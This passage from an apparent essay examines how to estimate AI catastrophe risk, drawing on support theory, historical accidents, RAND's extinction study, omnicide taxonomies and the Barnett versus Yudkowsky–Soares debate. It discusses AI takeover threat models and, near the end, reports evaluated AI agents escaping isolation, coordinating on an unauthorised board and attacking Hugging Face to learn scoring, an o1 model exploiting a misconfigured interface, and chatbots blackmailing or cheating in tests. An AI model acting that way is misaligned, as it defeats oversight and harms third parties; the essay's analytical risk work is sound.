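s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Suppose a driver's car won't start, and for her the usual causes have a support of 9 and "something else" has a support of 1. She will give "something else" a probability of 10 per cent. A friend then mentions a frozen fuel line, a faulty immobiliser and a mouse that has chewed through a wire. If each has a support of 1, she will give the three together a probability of 3/12, or 25 per cent, even though she has learned nothing new about her car.

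Tversky and Koehler tested the theory by asking students about causes of death. On average, the students estimated that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a 58 per cent chance of being from natural causes. But their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes were 22, 18 and 33 per cent, which add up to 73. Estimating the causes separately brought the students closer to the true figure, which was over 90 per cent.

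But listing unnatural causes separately made the students' estimates worse. They gave these causes 32 per cent as a single category, but 53 per cent in total when they judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. The right answer was under 10 per cent. So we can't assume that people who see more of the routes to a disaster will judge its probability more accurately.

Anyone who wants to persuade us can exploit this. If readers give every listed danger at least a 1 per cent chance, a list of 100 independent dangers will lead them to put the chance of at least one happening at 63 per cent or more. A doubter can do the reverse by dividing one route to catastrophe into 100 steps. If readers never give a step more than a 99 per cent chance, they will give the whole route at most a 37 per cent chance.

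### Castle Bravo

Three famous cases show how specialists can miss a danger outside the laboratory. In each, it matters whether nobody had thought of the danger or somebody had and others dismissed it. A wider search for dangers might help with the first problem, but the second requires a better way of handling warnings.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it was equivalent to 15 million. The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, which takes part in the fusion reaction. The designers expected lithium-7, which made up about 60 per cent of the lithium, to contribute almost nothing. But the fastest neutrons split lithium-7, which also produces tritium. The physicist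 Harold Agnew later said the designers had missed this reaction entirely.

This was a real failure of imagination. Nobody had warned of the danger, so handling warnings better wouldn't have helped, but more measurements of what fast neutrons do to lithium-7 might have.

The fallout was partly a different kind of failure, because the commanders had considered the danger and discounted it. At a briefing the night before the test, forecasters reported that winds at some heights were blowing towards Rongelap, and the commanders went ahead. However, they expected an explosion less than half as large as the real one. The fallout reached people on Rongelap and other atolls, as well as the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

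### Three Mile Island

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study of reactor accidents by a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen. Alongside fault trees, the team used event trees, which start from a failure and follow what might happen next. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

A committee under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study in 1978. It approved of the method and accepted that no fault tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. But it was "certain", Slovic and colleagues report, that the study had understated its margins of error, though it couldn't say by how much. Experts often understate their margins of error. Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment would have to be before its foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per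 cent chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and working independently, the chance of that happening would have been 1 in 128.

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and cooling water was escaping through it. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

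By then American commercial reactors had run for a total of 400 to 500 years. If WASH-1400's estimate was right, the chance of a core melting in that time was only about 2 per cent. So the accident is evidence that the estimate was too low, but it doesn't show that the analysts had failed to imagine this kind of accident. WASH-1400 treated both small leaks and operators' mistakes as important sources of risk.

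Much the same thing had happened before. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, wrote memos urging the company to give operators clearer instructions. The company still hadn't sent them out when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

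Lees (1982) argued that most industrial hazards have a "warning structure", meaning that several near misses will probably come before the worst accident. Davis-Besse fits this well, but its warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The nuclear industry took up risk assessment seriously after that accident, and NASA did so after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002).

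### The attacks of 11 September 2001

The official commission on 11 September concluded in 2004 that the attacks had revealed failures in imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The "failure of imagination" became the best known, but the commission also described several people who had imagined similar attacks. In 1995 a captured member of a bomb plot in the Philippines told investigators about an idea to crash a plane into CIA headquarters. Planners of a military exercise later proposed a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but others dropped it, partly because they thought it was unrealistic.

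In 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered suicide hijackings but judged them unlikely because hijackers who killed themselves couldn't bargain for the release of prisoners. The analysts had thought of the right method but were wrong about what the hijackers would want.

The main failure was therefore that people did too little with the idea. The commission complained that intelligence analysts never worked out what signs such a plot would produce, like extremists learning to fly airliners. It recommended making it routine to imagine possible attacks, work out what signs they would produce, look for those signs and prepare defences.

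Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. We remember the ones about hijacked planes because they came true, but officials had also received warnings of many attacks that never happened. To judge whether the officials were careless, we would need to know how many equally plausible warnings they had been right to ignore.

The size of the Castle Bravo explosion is the only one of these dangers that clearly nobody had imagined. These cases are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a catastrophe will come by a route nobody has thought of. They better support the worry that people will describe a danger correctly and those in charge will do too little about it.

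### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Analysts can never be sure that they have thought of everything, but they can allow for the chance that they haven't. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly speaking, this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

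P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, suppose the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the answer would still be about one in a million even if the report had claimed the catastrophe was impossible.

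Ord and colleagues think that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low. Medical journals retract only about six papers in every 100,000, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11 per cent of their statistical results, mostly from rounding or copying. Many of those errors were probably harmless, so the figures don't measure how often an error overturns a conclusion.

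To estimate the chance that an argument is sound, they divide it into a theory, a model and a calculation. If T, M and C mean that these are good enough, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

If there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the theory is adequate, a 99 per cent chance that the model is, and a 99.9 per cent chance that the calculation is right, there is only a 98.8 per cent chance that the whole argument is sound. Castle Bravo's designers had a good enough theory of nuclear physics, but their model left out a reaction. Calculations can go wrong even when the fault tree is complete. *Can We Trust PSA?* compared methods of calculating probabilities in fault trees and found that a standard one gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases.

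In general, an unknown flaw in an argument could just as easily mean that the risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The same reasoning applies to people who are nearly certain of disaster. Suppose an argument makes an AI catastrophe 99.9 per cent likely, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is only 10 per cent. The overall probability is then about 95 per cent. Estimates in the middle change much less. If an argument puts the risk at 10 per cent and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, allowing for that barely changes the figure.

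The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument fails. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who has bought a lottery ticket. We might be wrong about how the lottery works, and somebody may have fixed it, but we have no more reason to think it is fixed in Bob's favour than in anyone else's. So his chance of winning stays the same. Similarly, if an engineer's proof that a new swimming pool won't end civilisation contained a mistake, we wouldn't conclude that the pool had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending civilisation.

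The formula therefore can't show that AI is dangerous. We need another reason to think a catastrophe is plausible, such as a threat model or a defence of the capability-gap argument's premises. If we have such a reason, the formula is a good reply to a doubter who has found a flaw in every scenario and puts the risk at one in a billion.

A second argument for safety can help the doubter if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. But if both assume AI systems will stay under human control, they could easily both be wrong for the same reason.

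### Imagining too much

People can also overestimate a danger because they have imagined it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. Carter won, so the students who had imagined his victory made better predictions, but not because they knew more about the election.

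Carroll also asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups didn't differ in the results they predicted for the season, so the effect doesn't always appear. Asking people to explain the event as well as imagine it made no further difference in either study.

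Sherman, Cialdini, Reynolds and colleagues (1985) describe earlier experiments in which people who imagined being arrested, or winning a contest, came to think that event more likely to happen to them. Sherman and his colleagues then asked students to imagine catching a disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Imagining the disease made catching it seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver.

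Both results could affect people who ask how AI would cause a catastrophe. They may overestimate the danger from killer robots just because they can picture them easily, and underestimate the danger from a slow loss of control over the economy because they find it hard to picture.

Judgments of real dangers show a similar pattern. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found that people overestimated how often rare causes of death occurred, underestimated common ones, and exaggerated the frequency of some particular causes. On average, people estimated that tornadoes killed about 560 Americans a year, when the real number was about 100, and that diabetes killed about 1,500, when the real number was about 39,000. Newspapers reported tornado deaths but hardly ever mentioned diabetes.

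Discussing a remote danger can also make it seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues describe how leading researchers in genetic engineering drew attention to the remote risk that newly created organisms might escape and cause harm. The public praised them at first. Then the debate grew heated, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The researchers soon regretted raising the subject.

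Analysts may fail to imagine defences as well as dangers. The fire at Browns Ferry knocked out all the emergency core cooling systems, but the core didn't melt because the operators lowered the pressure in the reactor and kept the core under water with pumps meant for other jobs. An analyst who had foreseen the fire but not the improvisation might have predicted a meltdown. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than he expected, partly because farmers grew much more food from new varieties of wheat and rice.

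People also invent defences after an attack has begun. On 11 September, the passengers on the fourth plane learned by phone what had happened to the others and fought back. The plane crashed in a field before reaching the hijackers' target, little more than an hour after the first plane had hit the World Trade Center.

A risk estimate will be too low if it leaves out a danger and too high if it leaves out a defence. We can't assume that these errors cancel out, especially with AI. The passengers could learn from the earlier attacks, but nobody would be left to learn from an attack that killed everyone. A hostile AI, unlike a fire, might also try to stop people from improvising.

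### What helps

One way to look for missing dangers is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. Before starting a project, team members imagine that it has already failed, and each writes down why. This may encourage people to mention worries they would otherwise keep to themselves.

The evidence for the premortem is weaker than its reputation suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. He cited experiments from 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave more reasons for an event when they took it to be certain. But the researchers counted the reasons and didn't test whether they were correct. In a later experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, students lost more confidence in a university's plan for a flu epidemic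 after a premortem than after other exercises, such as listing pros and cons. Nobody knew whether the plan would have worked, so we can't tell whether the lower confidence was justified.

A premortem also asks people to imagine a failure vividly, and this alone can make the failure seem more likely. It would be safer to use premortems to find dangers and estimate their probability another way. A team could also imagine that the project had succeeded, or that people had averted the disaster, and write down how. This might reveal defences that the premortem missed, although there is little evidence on how well it works.

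Adding a category for "everything else" doesn't help much either. The people in the car experiment had one, and were warned that the list was probably incomplete, but still made the category far too small. A record of past failures is a better guide to how large it should be. In 1980 Slovic and colleagues reported that about one new dam in 300 failed while its reservoir was first being filled, but that engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure for new dams. A count of failed dams includes those that failed for reasons nobody had thought of. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so any figure for "everything else" is a guess.

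Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, recommend using several methods and asking people with different backgrounds. They argue that even the best experts may have an incomplete understanding of a new hazard, partly because their training narrows what they look at, and that outsiders may know something the experts don't. This advice is sensible, and following it would also make all the reviewers less likely to share one blind spot. But consulting more people doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a warning already given. The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had found the problem, and he needed a manager who had to either send out the new instructions or explain why not.

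Some precautions also work without a complete list of causes. Until the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant operators generally had to identify the kind of accident before they could choose an emergency procedure. Afterwards, American plants rewrote their procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as the temperature and pressure in the reactor. Operators can follow the new procedures even in an accident that no analyst foresaw, as long as their instruments show that something is wrong and enough of the equipment still works.

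## What a failed search for a scenario tells us

Many people doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe because the search for a way it could happen hasn't produced one that convinces them. That is evidence against the risk, but its strength depends on how good the search was. If you empty a drawer and don't find your passport, you know it isn't there, but if you only glance inside, it may well be under something else.

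Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, lets us put numbers on this. Call the danger real if AI could in fact cause a catastrophe by some route, and let p be the probability you gave to that before the search. Let d be the chance that the search finds a convincing scenario if the danger is real. Let f be the chance that it finds one if the danger isn't real, since a story can convince people and still have a hidden flaw. After a search that finds nothing, your probability should be

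p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

Suppose p is 10 per cent and f is zero. In 1,000 cases, the danger would be real in 100. If d is 0.8, the search finds a scenario in 80 of those and misses 20. It finds nothing in the 900 harmless cases, so the danger is real in 20 of the 920 failures, or 2.2 per cent. If d is only 0.2, the search misses 80 real dangers, so the danger is real in 80 of the 980 failures, or 8.2 per cent. Two people who started with the same p and heard about the same failed search could therefore reach probabilities that differ by almost a factor of four, because they disagree about how likely the search was to find a scenario if the danger was real.

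The starting figure of 10 per cent is only an example. Axios points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Bayes' rule gives only the amount by which evidence should change an opinion we already hold.

Repeated failures are stronger evidence if the searchers have different blind spots. If ten independent searches each had a 20 per cent chance of finding a real danger and all failed, a 10 per cent probability of danger would fall to about 1.2 per cent. But if all ten searchers consulted the same few books and overlooked the same things, their failures would be only slightly stronger evidence than a single failure.

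### When stories are easy to tell

A successful search for a scenario may tell us little. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, and a good storyteller has a 90 per cent chance of producing a plausible scenario if it is and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, she would produce a scenario in 90 of the 100 where the danger is real and in 540 of the 900 where it isn't. Her success would therefore raise the probability of danger from 10 per cent to only about 14. Her failure would lower it to 2.7 per cent, because she is four times as likely to fail if the danger isn't real.

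By these sums, both doubters and believers can be inconsistent. A doubter may say both that anybody can make up a story about AI and that nobody has given him a good one. He can hold both views only if he has a higher standard for the story he is asking for than for the stories he dismisses, because if good stories were that easy to make up, we would expect him to have heard one. A failed search means nothing only if d equals f, and in that case a successful search means nothing either. So a believer who dismisses failed searches because we can't expect to foresee what a superior mind would do can't also offer the story of Sable as evidence that the danger is real.

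Who is searching also matters. People who hope to find a scenario will accept a weak one more readily, so f is higher for them. A scenario that a sceptic reluctantly accepts is stronger evidence.

When a scenario involves weapons, the details that would convince an expert are often ones that nobody should publish, so a responsible author leaves them out and the published version sounds vague. We should therefore expect fewer convincing scenarios to be published than people have found, although this is no reason to assume that they have found any.

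### RAND's search

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published one of the most careful searches for a way AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove this, considering only whether an AI could kill everyone and not whether it would want to.

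The researchers examined nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate. They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, though billions might die. The fires would put less ash into the atmosphere than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

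The team was less reassuring about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the researchers thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that cut themselves off once they heard what was happening. The researchers wrote that they couldn't tell whether extinction was likely by this route but "cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*).

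The report found that ordinary global warming wouldn't cause human extinction, since people could move towards the poles, but that deliberately releasing far stronger greenhouse gases might. It calls such a release a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but says it is unclear how AI would help cause it.

The researchers concluded that for any of these to work, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps by accident.

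People often cite the study as a failed search, and the subtitle of Vermeer's article, which says that a little maths shows "it wouldn't be that easy", encourages that reading. But the team found one route that it couldn't rule out and another that might refute its hypothesis. Whether the search failed depends on how strictly we read the word "conclusively". Almost no future event could meet a strict standard before it happened, so if we insist on one, d is close to zero and we learn nothing from the failure. If a route that sceptical experts couldn't rule out is enough, the search succeeded, but it showed only that extinction may be possible.

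### How likely was RAND to find the danger?

For a single well-understood route, d can be high. Researchers know how many warheads there are and roughly what they would do, so if nuclear weapons alone could kill everyone, the team would probably have noticed. Its negative result is therefore good evidence about nuclear weapons, but much weaker evidence about AI. Suppose you thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the danger was real and, if it was, a one-in-ten chance that nuclear weapons were the only route. Ruling them out completely would lower your estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent.

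For the whole search, d is the chance that a real danger lies somewhere in the three areas, multiplied by the chance that the team would have recognised it there. If these chances were 50 and 60 per cent, d would be 0.3, and a complete failure would have reduced 10 per cent to 7.2 per cent. Both chances are guesses, and people who disagree about AI will guess differently.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on extinction risks, criticised the choice of areas in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to these methods. It also argued that extinction was the wrong threshold, because those who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had gained control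 in a similar way could take as long as it liked over anything it did next.

The example illustrates loss of control well, but it shows less about extinction. The German occupation of the Netherlands lasted five years and ended because other countries were still fighting. An AI would need to subdue everybody, or at least everybody who could come to the rescue. The objection still lowers d, since RAND's team looked for ways to kill people who were free to hide and resist, not people who had already given in.

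Several readers of the reply wanted more from it. One said it would have benefited from a concrete example, and another thought it should have started by naming a strategy RAND had missed. They have a point, since any list may be incomplete. The Observatory would have given us a much better idea of d if it had named a likely route outside the three areas. It did suggest that an AI could hire people to spread a disease instead of relying on robots, but RAND's report had already allowed for human help.

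### Two catalogues

Some authors set out to supply a scenario rather than test whether one exists. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* for people who ask "But how?". They define "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort the possibilities by who intends it: no one, states, other institutions such as companies, individuals, or an AI. They illustrate each category with one invented story.

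In the story where no one intends to kill, robots gradually replace people as workers, customers and voters. Farmland gives way to equipment for machines, and most people starve. In the story about states, automated defences answer each small violation with a larger one until the whole world is at war. In the other stories, a company fights governments with a pathogen, terrorists rehearse their attack in simulations, and AI systems take power and later find that they no longer need people.

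Critch and Tsimerman say that their five categories are exhaustive, and they are right, because every mass killing is either intended by somebody or not. But the categories cover every possible culprit, not every possible method. A fault tree built from them would have a complete top row but lack most of the branches below it, so the completeness problem remains.

As a search, the catalogue had a d close to 1 and a high f, because two capable authors who want a story for each category will nearly always write one. The stories should therefore barely change anyone's probability. They also skip the hardest steps. The authors admit that the terrorists' plan would normally have many points of failure, but in the story the terrorists work out "all the potential issues" by practising in a simulation. RAND's team spent much of its effort on such issues, including how anyone would reach isolated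 survivors. Only the story about AI systems clearly ends with everybody dead. In three of the others, "most" or "almost all" of the people left die, which would not count as extinction under RAND's definition. In the one about terrorists, "most or all" die.

The stories, which are threat models in narrative form, can still help a reader who thought only a hostile AI could be dangerous. They give that reader four other possible causes of harm to consider.

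Sienicki and Sienicki (8 October 2026) take almost the opposite approach in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They cover eight broad pathways, including dependence on shared infrastructure, military escalation, scientific misuse, the concentration of power, and several failures at once. They say that their list is not exhaustive, and they give no probability of extinction. They also don't treat evidence of serious harm as evidence of extinction. An argument that serious harm would lead to extinction has to explain how the harm spreads, why people fail to stop it, and why the survivors can't recover, with separate support for each step.

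The paper contains no complete scenario, but we shouldn't count it as a failed search. It omits operational detail by design, so it almost certainly wouldn't have presented a full and convincing plan, whether or not one exists. It is more useful as a list of the places where a scenario would have to be convincing. Sienicki and Sienicki find the evidence thin for the steps that lead to permanent outcomes.

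### Why a wide gap weakens the search

All these searchers were human, and the danger they were looking for might come from something much more capable. By Vinge's principle, we can't expect to foresee the moves of a far stronger player. So the wider the capability gap we assume, the lower we should set d, and the less a failed search can reassure us. With a starting probability of 10 per cent and an f of zero, the effect might look like this:

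| Assumed gap between the AI and the searchers | d | Probability after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.9 | 1.1% |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| Very large | 0.1 | 9.1% |

A failed search for a scenario is stronger evidence about modest AI systems than about the ones people fear most. An analyst who finds no way for today's chatbots to kill everyone has learned something useful about those chatbots, but less about far more capable systems.

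But there is a limit to how low d should go. A chess grandmaster can beat a beginner with a deep plan, but also with a four-move checkmate from a children's chess book. Greater ability adds methods we can't imagine, but the simpler methods remain available. If an AI were so capable that almost any plan would work, some of those plans should be simple enough for us to describe. A believer who thinks d is tiny needs to explain why we wouldn't find any of them when we searched.

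A search for a convincing scenario may fail because nobody can check one of the steps. We may be able to describe a simple plan, such as an AI persuading officials to hand over control, and still be unable to judge whether it would work, because nobody has seen how persuasive such an AI would be. A doubter would then find the scenario unconvincing, but our inability to check the step doesn't show that it would succeed.

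A low d also doesn't justify the starting probability. Someone who began at 10 per cent and ends at 9.1 per cent still needs a reason for the 10 per cent, and a failed search can't provide one.

### The charge that nobody can test the case

We should be suspicious of a theory that becomes harder to refute as its claims become more extreme. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

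Barnett and colleagues ask that a prediction about future AI systems follow from a theory that has passed tests on present ones. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training gives AI systems alien preferences that their developers didn't intend. Barnett and colleagues call that theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about systems weaker than a superintelligence.

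The online notes to the book do offer evidence from existing systems. They list chatbots that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks, flattered users or encouraged their delusions, and argue that this is what alien drives would look like. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the list fits a theory of "human drives" better. They add that such behaviour is rare. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations the developers never trained for, and hardly anybody catches one plotting to kill everyone.

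Yudkowsky and Soares discount that good behaviour because developers trained the systems until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that we could explain away anyone's kindness like this. A colleague who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither today's language models nor how easy it would be to make them act friendly, and afterwards claimed that their theory had been compatible with both. They therefore call the book's method closer to theology than to science.

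Their last objection is to the claim that we will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI can kill us, when engineers can correct their mistakes, and a time after, when they can't. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but far too weak to take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar stage, during which people can find and fix problems, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

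### The replies

The essay also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers responded. One objected to the demand for a single kind of evidence. Another argued that some dangerous behaviour won't appear, or will be trivial to counter, until systems become very capable, so logical arguments are the only warning we can expect. He added that when researchers produce the behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial, although it was only meant to show that the behaviour is plausible. A third thought the argument about alien preferences missed the point, since a human who became superintelligent might also be dangerous, for ordinary selfish reasons. But another reader, who had listened to interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares, also wanted more empirical evidence from them.

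The comparison with the cookies is weaker than it looks. We trust the colleague because we know a lot about colleagues, including that very few of them poison people, and because nobody coached this one to seem generous. A job applicant who has spent months practising for the interview is a closer match. His good manners are still some evidence of his character, but weaker evidence than if we had met him by chance.

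Yudkowsky and Soares can also give more weight to bad behaviour than to good without contradicting themselves. Suppose an AI would behave well in 99 per cent of tests if its aims were what the developers wanted, and in 95 per cent if they weren't. Starting from even odds, one good result lowers the probability of bad aims from 50 per cent to 49, while one bad result raises it to 83. But a hundred independent good results would bring it below 2 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the results aren't independent, because the same training produced the same pleasant manner every time. That is reasonable, but they ought to say what good behaviour would count as evidence of good aims, and how much of it they would need to see.

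This is Barnett and colleagues' strongest point. If an AI's blackmail is evidence for the theory and its friendliness isn't evidence against it, we need to know in advance what would count against it. The same requirement applies to their own view that developers can make AI safe through repeated correction, but they don't say how many serious failures, or what kind, would change their minds.

A claim that can't be tested directly can still be true and scientific. Nobody has tested what a full nuclear war would do to the climate, but RAND's team still used estimates of it, because researchers have studied bombs, fires and soot separately. Parts of the case about AI can also be tested. Nobody can safely test whether a far more capable AI would defeat humanity, but researchers can test whether training produces the aims developers want, and whether bad behaviour stays visible as systems improve.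 The objection that the case is untestable therefore applies fully to the claim that AI would defeat humanity, and only partly to the rest.

### Models that leave the danger out

When an experiment would be too dangerous, scientists often study a simplified model. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what such a model would have to contain. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an AI pursues it to the extreme, leads to human extinction, and they name it after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, or on whether anyone could build an AI capable of pursuing a goal that far.

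They explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice has pointed hers straight at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model for settling the argument can get many things wrong, but it must include the Moon's motion. A model with a fixed Moon will show the rocket landing whether Bob is right or not.

Kovarik and colleagues then do the same for a common argument about extinction. It says that people will describe their values imperfectly, that an AI with a slightly wrong goal will have reason to take the world apart for resources, that humans can't survive this, and that a powerful enough AI will get around any restrictions. A model for testing the argument needs at least these features:

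- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" must be hard to specify. A model in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" assumes the difficulty away.
- The AI must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything in its surroundings.
- Something in the model must represent human extinction.
- There must be some way around restrictions, for instance through other agents, through copies of the AI, by tampering with the restrictions themselves, or by means that the designers didn't know about.

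The designers must also have tried to make the model resemble what it represents. The authors say a model of chess meets this condition for someone studying chess, but not for someone using it as a metaphor for a war between two medieval kingdoms.

In our formula, a model without these features has d equal to f, so its results should not change our estimate of the risk. If nobody in a simulated world can die, for example, the simulation will show no extinction whether the danger is real or not. A model with a "harm" button that kills everyone will show extinction in either case.

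Each added feature makes a model harder to solve. Experts can find a provably best strategy for some forms of poker, but not for anything like the real world. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that the models simple enough to analyse may be uninformative, while experiments with real systems may require building the AI whose safety is in question. Extinction from AI might then be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

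They present this as a possibility and haven't proved that every suitable model would be too hard to solve. They also mention that researchers could get around the problem by splitting the question into parts and studying each separately. But their argument should worry anybody who relies on a tidy mathematical result, including one that favours the pessimists. If a model leaves out what matters in practice, a proof that its idealised agent seeks power has the same weakness as a proof that it doesn't.

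### What researchers could test now

Sienicki and Sienicki propose replacing the question "Will AI cause extinction?" with narrower ones that have measurable answers. They would ask how often overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour early enough for a response to work, how often they can then stop it, and how often people restore the services that fail after a specified disruption. If overseers detected 90 per cent of cases in time and stopped 90 per cent of those, about one case in five would still get through. The answers would hold only for the systems and conditions tested.

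Researchers could also test the claim that we get only one try on a small scale. They could develop safeguards on a weak model, apply them unchanged to a stronger model that is still harmless, and see how many hold. It would support Barnett and colleagues if the safeguards kept working from one generation to the next, and Yudkowsky and Soares if they regularly failed. Neither result would settle what happens after a much larger jump in capability.

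We should be able to estimate d for some kinds of search. Before a company tests its AI agents in a closed environment, it could ask analysts to list every way they think an agent might escape, and then seal the list. If agents later escaped in ten ways and the list contained three of them, d would be about 0.3 for similar analysts looking for similar escapes. Software engineers have long done something similar by planting known faults in a program and counting how many the testers find.

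Bets are another option. One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines for AI, or against what they supposedly imply. A bet can work if it is settled before a catastrophe, but nobody could collect on a bet that everyone would die.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The incident was an unplanned test of foresight. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on it, and METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, published its own investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seem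 to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Researchers had described this type of failure long before. Sienicki and Sienicki note that in 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote about systems that cause harm because their reward doesn't capture what the designers want. Kovarik and colleagues cite a well-known early example, an AI that played a boat-racing game by going in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race. In 2024, they listed tampering with restrictions and acting through other agents among the ways to get around human control. Even Barnett and colleagues, writing eight months before the attack, counted "reward hacking", or getting a high score by unintended means, among the most plausible risks from AI.

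The closest precedent came from OpenAI itself. Its September 2024 safety report on the o1 models describes a hacking test in which the target had failed to start. Instead of solving the test as intended, the model explored the network, found a badly configured control interface on the machine running the test, and used it to start the target in a way that revealed the answer.

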